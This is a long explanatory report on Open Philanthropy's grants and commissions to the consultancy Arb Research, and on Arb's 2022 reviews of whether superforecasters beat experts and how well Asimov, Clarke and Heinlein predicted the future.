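# Open Philanthropy's funding of Arb Research: the grants, the reports and their use

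## Who paid whom, how much and for what

Arb Research is a small consultancy that Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin founded in 2021. It reviews literature, builds datasets and makes forecasts for clients, mostly on artificial intelligence, forecasting and pandemics. One client is Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy has paid Arb for research and has also given it grants, three of which are public and total $100,000. Arb's two best-known reports for this circle, both about how well people predict the future, came out in 2022, before any of the three grants, and neither has a public price.

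### The funder

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving mainly advises donors, of whom Good Ventures is by far the largest. Its staff choose causes, look for organisations worth supporting and recommend grants, so its grant pages use the verb "recommended" rather than "made".

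Open Philanthropy had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion by the time it was renamed, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The money went to causes including malaria vaccine trials, campaigns for farm animals, housing reform and, from 2015, AI safety. The new name came with a push to attract other donors. The organisation directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. By November 2025, it had directed more than twice that amount that year. Its former programme areas became funds that other donors can pay into. All of Arb's known grants predate this change.

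In a field like lead poisoning, Coefficient Giving can use blood lead levels to estimate what a dollar achieved. For global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system out of control, it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less useful, so it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking the candidates against one another. Arb's grants are all in this second group, so the funder has probably never calculated a return on them.

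### The consultancy

Both founders came from the world that Arb now serves. Yagudin also co-runs Samotsvety Forecasting, a forecasting team whose record Yagudin sums up as "pretty good at darts". Leech was still working on a PhD in AI at the University of Bristol in early 2024. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Arb* entry gives the founding year and lists posts by the firm and its associates, on subjects as far apart as AI sentience and the governing of space settlements. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.)

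Within six months of starting, Arb had worked on vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics, grantmaking and large-scale data collection, and was helping Emergent Ventures and Schmidt Futures, two other philanthropic funders, with a programme for AI talent. Around the start of 2024, Arb wrote in a hiring notice that its staff included a philosophy PhD, a machine learning PhD, a superforecaster and two college dropouts. They worked remotely, though they had spent half of 2022 in one place. Arb also mentioned in the notice that it had recently turned towards biotech and events. The largest of the three grants paid for an event.

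Arb has stayed small. In 2025 it completed 37 projects with the equivalent of 4.8 full-time staff, according to the copy of its project list in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*. That is a little under seven person-weeks per project. Arb credited 27 people by first name in its review of the year, so many of them must have been part-timers or contractors. It also wrote that most of the year's work was private, which limits what outsiders can learn about its clients and income.

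Arb's client list has widened, at least as Arb presents it. When Open Philanthropy made its first published grant to Arb, it described Arb as serving nonprofits, "largely within the effective altruism community". In March 2026 Arb's homepage, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research*, listed its clients as the payments company Stripe, the think tank SCSP, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the Mercatus Center, the AI safety organisation FAR AI and the Institute for Progress. The page ended with two names, Leech's and Charles Dillon's. It did not name Yagudin there, although Arb still described him as a director in January 2024 and credited him in its review of 2025. The date Dillon replaced him is not public.

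### The three published grants

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $25,000 | Hiring additional staff | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |
| November 2024 | $5,000 | Updating the 2023 survey of AI safety research agendas | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |
| April 2025 | $70,000 | A four-day retreat on AI governance | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |

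"Capacity building" here means increasing the number of people who work on these risks and helping them do it well. On its page for the staff grant, the funder describes the aim as growing and empowering a community. So although two of the three grants concern AI directly, the money came from a programme focused mainly on people and the ties between them.

The first grant is the most open-ended. Open Philanthropy wrote only that the $25,000 would help Arb hire, without specifying a number of posts or a project. Arb's staff later roughly estimated from the records of the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker, that funding an AI safety researcher for a year costs about $80,000. At that rate, $25,000 covers a bit less than four months of one person, which could pay for a trial period or bridge a gap between contracts but not employ someone new for long. There is no public record of whom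 Arb hired with the money, if anyone, and without a headcount from before the grant, we can't tell from the 4.8 full-time equivalents of 2025 whether it led to a hire.

Open Philanthropy's $5,000 grant supported a new version of Arb's 2023 survey of AI safety agendas. By the same measure, the money covers about three weeks of one researcher's time.

The four-day retreat took $70,000, or 70% of the total. The amount, date and purpose come from a third-party copy of the funder's grants database; no official page for the grant has turned up. No list of participants, programme or write-up has turned up either, so nobody outside can check whether the largest published payment to Arb achieved anything. The price is hard to judge without a headcount. It works out at about $2,300 a head for thirty people or half that for sixty, presumably including travel, venue and Arb's own time. The lack of a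 write-up is weak evidence about the event itself, because people who organise retreats on governance often want participants to talk freely, and a capacity-building programme may count new acquaintances and later collaborations as the result.

No award to Arb after April 2025 has surfaced.

### Grants and commissions

A grant supports something the recipient wants to do. The funder agrees to the purpose and, in this case, lists the award in a public database. A commission is a purchase in which a client pays somebody to answer a question. The client usually sets the scope and can often decide whether anyone else sees the answer. A commission need not appear in any list of grants.

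Grants and commissions can be hard to tell apart. A $5,000 grant for a new edition of a particular survey looks much like a commission for a small piece of work. The staff grant was clearly not a commission, since it paid for Arb to expand and Arb didn't have to produce a document in return.

Open Philanthropy has commissioned research from others too. In 2019 it ordered forecasts on AI progress, which were made in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Four years later, one of its employees assessed how they had turned out (Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Arb's two 2022 reports are more like that commission than like the grants in the table. None of the three grants could have paid for those reports, because the earliest came in February 2023 and none of their stated purposes mentions past work.

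*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the first of the reports, reviewed the studies on whether top forecasters beat subject experts. It was published in March 2022; "technicalities" is Leech's name on the Effective Altruism Forum. A line near the end reads "Research funded by Open Philanthropy". The report also seems to have been commissioned, as somebody gave the researchers a starting set of studies and general advice on how to search. Among the people they thanked for comments were Luke Muehlhauser and Javier Prieto, both of Open Philanthropy, with the usual note that commenters do not necessarily endorse the result.

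Judging by those two names, Muehlhauser's AI governance team may have ordered the review, though the review does not name a team. That team looked after forecasting, which became an official grantmaking area with its own staff only later. When *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) announced the new area, Prieto had recently moved there from Muehlhauser's team. If the team did order the review, it probably wanted to know how good forecasters are before deciding whether to pay for forecasts.

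It is less clear who paid for the second report, in which Arb scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who noted in a footnote that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy at the time, presented the results on his blog, Cold Takes, in June 2022. The post, *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022), shows that he set the task. He writes "I asked Arb", explains that he picked the three writers by half-remembering the phrase "Big Three" and googling it, and adds that he chose not to have Arb look into how confident they had been. He does not say who paid for the work.

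Karnofsky may have commissioned the work privately or through Open Philanthropy. His post is in the first person and supports an argument he had been making on his own blog, that this may be the most important century for humanity, which suggests a private commission. But Muehlhauser had already put a fair amount of effort into the same question at Open Philanthropy, so the work also fitted the funder's research, and Karnofsky, as chief executive, could have drawn on its budget. Arb's homepage does not settle the question, because it lists the project only as past work, with a link to Karnofsky's post. Arb's longer project list, which Longterm Wiki copied, gives a client beside each entry and so may show who paid.

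Karnofsky asked the question and used the answer, but it is unclear from the record whether he or Open Philanthropy paid. This hardly matters for judging the report, since he would have read it either way, but it affects the total Open Philanthropy has spent on Arb. The $100,000 is a minimum. The forecasting review is additional, the futurists report may be, and any private work that Arb did for Open Philanthropy and has not published would be too.

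### How much work, at what price

The forecasting review took 2.1 person-weeks, according to technicalities and colleagues. That is less than a third of the average Arb project in 2025, and very little for a document that people in the field went on to argue about in detail. At the $80,000 a year mentioned above, the labour comes to about $3,200. Consultancies charge more than salary to cover overheads and weeks without work, but even at three times that rate the bill would have been under $10,000. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess.

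The futurists report was a bigger job. Karnofsky says it took about eight weeks, but that is calendar time and is not comparable with the 2.1 person-weeks. Arb gathered 475 files of the three writers' nonfiction, searched them for predictions and worked with contractors to score the hundreds it found. It later offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got it to correct. One person working full time for eight weeks would cost about $12,000 at the same rate, but several people clearly took part, and their number and hours are not public.

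One Arb commission has a public price, though Open Philanthropy did not order it. AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks, paid Arb $10,000 to assess its impact. The results are in Holton and Yagudin (2024), *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. When a reader asked in the comments what such an assessment costs, Sam Holton, the lead author, declined to give an estimate, saying that it was not really his department and that the price depended on the size of the programme and what the client wanted to measure. One of the camp's organisers gave the figure the next day and said the money came from separate funding they had found for the purpose.

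For that sum the camp got a survey with 24 replies, about a tenth of everyone who had ever taken part, and a search through the later careers of 101 people from three of the camps. Of those 101, 21 had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp, and eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields. From this Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Their middle estimate of the cost was $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. The $80,000 benchmark also comes from this report. Two authors and two data collectors worked on it.

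The assessment shows how closely connected the people in this market are. Both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp they had been hired to assess, and they and the organisers could comment on the draft. Arb disclosed this at the top and said that Holton's investigation was independent. Arb's connection to Open Philanthropy is financial, since Open Philanthropy has been both its client and its benefactor. That gives Arb a reason to keep the funder happy, though nothing public suggests that it changed a finding to do so. Arb has also publicly proposed evaluating big foundations, such as the Global Fund and the Gates Foundation. It argued in a list of project ideas that persuading a couple of people inside one can redirect massive amounts of money.

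## Do top forecasters beat experts? The 2022 literature review

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers have often made predictions about the grants they approve, as Tereick noted in 2024. The organisation has also funded Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs experiments on how well people predict. A funder that relies on forecasts has to decide whom to ask. On a question about bird flu, it could ask virologists, or generalists who know little about viruses but have a good record of predicting many kinds of events. If the generalists are a lot better, it should buy their forecasts and perhaps trust them over its own specialists.

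In early 2022, many people around effective altruism thought that generalist forecasters were much better than experts. Stephen Clare, who read Arb's review when it came out, commented that this idea had become "too much of a community shibboleth". The idea came mostly from a contest that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded from 2010 to 2015. Teams of researchers competed to get the most accurate geopolitical forecasts out of a crowd. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Each year it selected the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams. A company called Good Judgment later grew out of the project. In *Superforecasters*, written for the company, Karvetski (2021) wrote that superforecasters were "over 30% more accurate" than intelligence analysts who forecast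 the same events with access to classified information.

### The search

Whoever commissioned the review gave Arb three starting points: the Good Judgment Project, the studies of the researcher Tom McAndrew, and a disease-forecasting project by Johns Hopkins University and the forecasting company Hypermind. They also gave general advice, such as looking for review articles and checking researchers' homepages. Arb reports that a Google Scholar search for studies funded by the IARPA contest returned nothing. It then searched for related IARPA programmes and for phrases such as "superforecasters", "wisdom of crowds" and "judgemental forecasting", combined with "experts" and "comparison". Arb also found two more unusual sources through a database of prediction markets: a market on Hollywood films and a game in which players predict US Supreme Court rulings.

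In 2.1 person-weeks Arb could trawl widely but not reanalyse anybody's data, and it said it hoped someone else would do so.

Arb left out the book that started the argument, Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), because nobody had identified any skilled amateur forecasters by then. Leech went back to check it a month later. Several people, including Leech, had remembered the book as showing that top generalists match experts. But the "dilettantes" who matched the experts in the main experiment had PhDs and were forecasting outside their own area, and Tetlock defines the term only in the last appendix.

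### What Arb concluded

Arb first split "forecasters are better" into separate claims, because people often use evidence for one to support another. The table gives Arb's conclusions after a correction described below.

| Question | Arb's conclusion | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do forecasters beat the public? | Yes | 99% |
| Do they beat simple statistical models? | Yes | 95% |
| Do they beat analysts with classified information? | About level when both groups use a market; the 30% gap is partly due to aggregation | 85% |
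| Does a plain average of forecasters beat the intelligence community? | No, it did notably worse | None |
| Does a crowd of forecasters beat a crowd of experts? | By about 3%, in one unpublished study | None |
| Is it fairly easy to become a top forecaster? | Perhaps, for experts with basic training who forecast regularly | 33% |
| Does expertise matter more in fields like machine learning? | Perhaps, so try machine learning professionals who like forecasting | 40% |

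Arb called the first claim almost trivial, because people who take up forecasting follow the news more closely than most. The last two claims are hunches. Arb listed them under its conclusions, although it thought each was more likely wrong than right, or at least not established.

### Where the 30% came from

The figure comes from an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market that the intelligence agencies had opened on their classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a $1 contract trading at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The analysts traded points rather than money, and about 4,300 of them made some 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*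 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Most of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers instead used a prediction poll, in which they typed in probabilities and the organisers combined them.

Goldstein and colleagues scored both with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, call the outcome 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, take the difference between that and the forecast, and square it. Zero is perfect and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score but leaves percentage comparisons alone.)

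Over 139 questions, the analysts' market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, an improvement of 34.7%. But the "best method" was a way of combining forecasts.

Suppose five forecasters all say 70%, so their average is also 70%. An extremizing rule pushes the group's answer away from 50%, for example by squaring the odds. Odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, which is a probability of about 84%. The squared error falls from 0.09 to about 0.024 if the event happens, and rises from 0.49 to about 0.71 if it doesn't. Over many questions, the rule reduces the average error if the events that such a group puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. That is plausible when the five people each have different evidence, since each would be more confident after seeing what the others had. If they all read the same newspaper article, the rule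 makes the group's forecast overconfident.

The project's winning algorithm, All Surveys Logit, combined people's most recent forecasts, giving extra weight to forecasters with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychometric scores, and then extremized the result. The analysts' forecast was the price in their market, without any of these adjustments.

The project also ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, which allows a fairer test. This market did about as well as the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in this fairer comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. Yagudin argues that the analysts would probably have done far better in a poll too, because the project's poll did far better than its market even though both drew on more or less the same pool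 of people.

This is a reasonable inference, but nobody polled the analysts. Other research only partly supports it. For *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, researchers had people state a probability before each trade in a market on geopolitical events. When they aggregated these probabilities with algorithms, the results were at least as accurate as the market's prices. That is a weaker finding than Arb's figures, which show All Surveys Logit beating the project's own market by more than a quarter.

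Another concern is that Goldstein and colleagues chose All Surveys Logit from about twenty methods after seeing the results. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so the choice probably didn't inflate the gap much.

The two groups differed in other ways. The volunteers got gift cards, and the analysts may have put too much trust in information because it was secret. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, pointed out in the comments that a classified market can admit few traders, which makes its prices less reliable. Ruhl also objected that analysts specialise, and outsiders don't know whether they kept to their specialities in the market. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been betting on the rouble. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about experts. Leech agreed, and said Arb was only "resetting the table" because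 people had been using the study as strong evidence.

### The correction

Arb also made a mistake in its original text, which said Goldstein and colleagues had found that *superforecasters* outperformed the intelligence community. The day after publication, a commenter named Tim Oliver objected that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters.

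Yagudin had good reason to think otherwise. A 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others described the study as showing that superforecasters beat the analysts by roughly 30%, so the project's own leaders had misdescribed it in print. Yagudin also argued that the algorithm must perform at least as well as superforecasters, since it was the best method tested. Oliver asked whether Arb had checked with Good Judgment. Arb emailed the company and changed the wording the same day, to "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method". On 14 March 2022 Yagudin reported the company's answer that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Arb now knew of no research that compared superforecasters with the analysts' market.

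Two of Good Judgment's staff, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published a response conceding that the company's website had added to the confusion with "imprecise language", and that there were no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They stood by the 34.7% figure for the project's methods. They also compared superforecasters with the analysts indirectly. In the following year of the contest, superforecasters did have their own market, and the company's data scientist found no statistically significant difference between that market and the All Surveys Logit algorithm. Since the algorithm had beaten the analysts by 34.7% a year earlier, a superforecaster market might have beaten them too.

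That argument is weak because it combines results from two different years, and because a difference that isn't significant may still be sizeable. They gave no figures for the difference. The argument is still awkward for Arb, because if superforecasters did that well in a market, the market format can't be the whole reason the analysts lagged behind. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) supports this, as it found that elite forecasters improved results in both markets and polls. The effects of choosing people and choosing a formula are hard to separate anyway, because an algorithm that gives more weight to good forecasters is partly a way of choosing people.

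Nobody has established where the 30% figure came from. It first appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed. Ruhl said someone had leaked results to Ignatius. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wondered whether the results were from the previous year. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quoted a more careful version of the claim, in which the project beat the analysts' market by "25 or 30 percent" and superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin. People repeating the claim may have conflated these two comparisons.

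### Diseases, and a second look in 2023

Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on the same questions. It was an unpublished extension of the Johns Hopkins and Hypermind project, in which volunteers forecast outbreaks of 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. Many of the volunteers worked in public health, and others were experienced forecasters whom Hypermind had recruited from its own market. The forecasters did about 3% better than the experts. People who were both health experts and experienced forecasters did best.

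An advantage of 3% is close to none. But the test may have understated the forecasters' advantage over experts in general, since the experts in it had all volunteered to forecast and a typical epidemiologist might do worse.

Leech and Yagudin returned to the subject a year later in an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy. They wrote that reviewing the evidence had reduced their confidence in the "forecaster advantage", but they still tentatively gave top forecasters a small advantage over both experts and markets in fields that researchers have studied, such as politics. Elsewhere they suspected an advantage of "10% or more" over experts without training in probabilistic forecasting. The evidence for this is thin. The 10% from the market comparison wasn't significant and didn't concern top forecasters specifically. They also cited COVID-19, where Metaculus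 users beat a panel of experts on American cases and deaths. But Metaculus users didn't put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine above 50% until mid-February 2022, when US intelligence had been calling the risk "very high" for some time. The essay also describes Goldstein's paper as a comparison of experts and superforecasters, an error that Arb had corrected the year before.

The review's better argument is that good forecasters are easier to identify than good experts, which matters even if forecasters aren't more accurate. A policymaker can use public scores to find a very good forecaster in seconds, while experts mostly have degrees and publications, which are weak evidence of how well they predict. The policymaker may therefore be choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert.

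Accurate forecasts can still go unused. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the analysts' prediction market, whose forecasts had proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. Its funding ran out in 2020. More than half of the interviewees blamed decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 60% blamed bureaucratic politics.

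### What Open Philanthropy did with the review

Prieto and Muehlhauser both commented on the review. When Open Philanthropy announced forecasting as a new grantmaking area in February 2024, Prieto was one of the forecasting team's two full-time staff. The team's work included Open Philanthropy's internal forecasts as well as grants, so he was in a position to act on the review's findings.

No known Open Philanthropy document credits the review with a decision, and Tereick didn't mention Arb when announcing the programme. Tereick wrote that the team was still uncertain which type of project was most promising and expected to fund several. In the discussion under the announcement, a reader cited Arb for the lack of good evidence that generalists beat experts. The reader also thought that effective altruists overrate superforecasters and that most of the funder's forecasting grants looked less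 valuable than its AI safety grants.

Launching the programme was still consistent with the review. As Leech and Yagudin pointed out, generalists who only match experts are worth paying if the experts are busy.

### Do forecasts about AI need AI experts?

Arb assigned 40% to the idea that expertise helps in forecasting machine learning, so a funder might get better forecasts from machine learning professionals who enjoy forecasting than from generalists. Its main reason was that predicting what the next AI systems will do requires understanding how they improve with scale. Evidence on this has since appeared, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute.

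In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, along with nearer events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
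| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. The experts' error is 29% lower, which is close to the famous margin but in the experts' favor. However, both scores are very poor, and the four results aren't independent tests, because AI progressed faster than expected in all of them. Anyone who was generally optimistic about AI progress would have scored better.

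Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage was specific to AI. Talking to experts doesn't seem to have given the forecasters the same advantage. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion in the same tournament, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

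The tournament also counts against a conclusion that Arb had held with 95% confidence. Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple models, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, 95% now looks too high, because whether the claim holds depends so much on which questions are asked.

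Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider range of AI forecasts in October 2026 and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that by July. Some of Todd's evidence comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, so the two sources overlap.

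Expertise in a field does not guarantee accurate forecasts about it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. This fits Arb's suggestion to look for professionals who are keen on forecasting rather than professionals in general.

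Forecasters who specialise in AI have done fairly well. The scenario *AI 2027*, written by a group of such specialists, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Forecasting over a single year may be easier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, against an actual result of 40.7%. The survey's one bad miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was too low.

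All this would justify giving Arb's guess a probability above 40%, at least for questions about how capable AI will become. But forecasts vary a lot among both experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030, far above the median. A funder that picked those people by their record on AI questions might not need the experts.

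Open Philanthropy might not need top forecasters or experts for much longer. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest. That lead was not statistically significant, and a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Alexander's first open problem is whether AI can handle conditional questions, about what would follow if something else happened first. Nearly all of grantmakers' questions are conditional, because they want to know what will happen if they fund a project and what will happen if they don't.

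## Scoring the predictions of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Most of the forecasts in the previous section were for a few months or years ahead. Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well people predict events decades away, because his case that AI could make this the most important century depends on predictions that far ahead. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a common objection by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, if you don't just select the ones famous for getting big things right. If they were hopeless, even an argument with no visible flaw deserves little trust, and people should perhaps work on present problems instead.

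Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had both looked for systematic evidence and found little, so Karnofsky tried a simpler approach, described in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He wanted people who had predicted things a bit like advances in AI, who had probably thought about them reasonably hard, and who hadn't become famous for being right. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein are famous for their stories instead. Arb ignored the stories and scored only what the three had said about the future in books, essays and interviews.

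Some readers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, doubted that this removes the selection problem. A science fiction writer whose imagined futures soon look silly may never become a classic, and Asimov was often invited on television as a futurist. The worry is fair for Asimov but less convincing for the group, since it includes Heinlein, whose prediction record is very poor.

### How Arb did it

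Arb estimated that its 475 files held about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. It searched them by matching patterns in the text and then by hand. Contractors then helped with the scoring. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer writes that Arb used workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Spicer also estimates that the whole project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting data. If so, Karnofsky's "about 8 weeks" also describes the labour, and $12,000 is a reasonable guess at the total salary cost.

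Each prediction got four labels:

- **Correctness.** Two points for unambiguously right, one for ambiguous or a near miss, zero for unambiguously wrong.
- **Category.** Pure technology, technology and the economy, or technology and culture. Arb dropped predictions that had nothing to do with technology.
- **Horizon.** The number of years between the prediction and its target date. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. Clarke's undated claims from 1960 came due in 1997.
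- **Difficulty.** 1 for something already generally known, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for speculative but on trend, 4 for above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 for prescient, with no trend to go on.

In its public data file for Clarke, Arb combines these labels into a score by multiplying four numbers: a weight for the category (1, 0.66 or 0.33), the base-10 logarithm of the horizon in years, the difficulty divided by 5, and the correctness divided by 2. For example, Clarke wrote in 1986 that robots would be doing heavy construction work by 2019. Arb labelled this a correct prediction about pure technology, with a difficulty of 3 and a horizon of 33 years. The logarithm of 33 is about 1.52, so the score is 1 × 1.52 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.91. A near miss would have scored half as much. Karnofsky mostly ignored these scores and counted hits and misses, which is easier to understand but gives no extra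 credit for bold predictions.

### The results

Karnofsky's main tables cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, including those with filled-in dates. His hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. In the last column below, ambiguous predictions count as misses.

| Writer | Predictions | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Ambiguous as misses |
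|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | All | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov | Technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke | Technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Heinlein | All | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein | Technology only | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |

In Asimov's first row, 23 out of 52 predictions (44%) are correct if ambiguous cases are left out, and 23 out of 66 (35%) if they are counted as misses. Arb's own figures differ from Karnofsky's mainly because the "strict correct" measure in Arb's file counts only unambiguous hits. Karnofsky also left out the few short-range predictions. One was Clarke's claim in 1986 that there would be no tangible progress in space exploration from 1973 until at least 1993, which Arb had scored as both correct and difficult. More than half of that period was already over when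 Clarke wrote. Corrections since publication have also changed some numbers, which may be why Karnofsky's text puts Heinlein "closer to 35%" when his table gives 32%.

One of Asimov's best predictions comes from a 1964 *New York Times* article in which he imagined visiting the World's Fair of 2014. He wrote that people would use the screen of a phone "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". In the same article, he wrongly expected land vehicles to hover "a foot or two off the ground". *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964*, in Scientific American, is a report card on the article.

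Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. Heinlein's correct predictions included the impossibility of time travel. Karnofsky was at first impressed by Heinlein's prediction that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but he then found another passage in which Heinlein predicted they would conquer it.

All three writers predicted pure technology better than its effects on the economy and culture. Excluding the technology predictions leaves hit rates of 32% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 19% for Heinlein. Scientific American took a similar view of Asimov's article, finding that technology had been easier to foresee than human nature. This complicates Karnofsky's use of the data, because a forecast that AI will transform the world is about both what machines will be able to do and how society will respond, and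 the writers were much worse at predicting the second.

### Disputes over the scores

Some readers took up Arb's offer of $5 per corrected cell. Heinlein had predicted that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had scored this as correct, apparently because of autopilots and a military command post. When a reader objected, Arb's data collector agreed and said Arb had already caught the mistake but fixed it in the wrong copy of the data. The collector changed the score to ambiguous and offered the reader $10, though the reader thought the prediction was clearly wrong.

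Another reader asked why Asimov had apparently predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. The book was mostly about the year 2000, but that passage gave no date before the year 3000, so Arb reclassified the prediction as unresolved. This removed a miss from Asimov's record, whereas the first correction had removed a hit from Heinlein's.

Other disagreements remained unresolved. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. Arb read this as a failed prediction of commercial trips to other planets, but a reader thought Heinlein meant that the technology would be ready once somebody paid for it. I doubt any scoring rule could resolve this, since Heinlein was writing to entertain and may have enjoyed the ambiguity.

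Arb's file for Clarke has some further problems:

- Arb split one sentence from 1986, about the jobs robots would do by 2019, into at least five entries. Four of them (undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors) count as hits, and "cybernetic companions" counts as a miss. The entries are hardly independent, so 325 predictions are worth less as evidence than the number suggests.
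- Some entries seem to come from imagined scenes in a nonfiction book. A character begins "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, and teenagers steal "stratocruisers". Arb scored both as wrong, although Karnofsky says that fiction was never a source.
- In 1960 Clarke wrote that the time would come when surgeons could operate a world away from their patients. Arb scored this as wrong, with the note "Rare and dodgy". Clarke gave no date, so it is hard to see how he could have been wrong yet.

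These three problems don't all push in the same direction, and the last two probably made Clarke look worse than he was.

### From hit rates to AI

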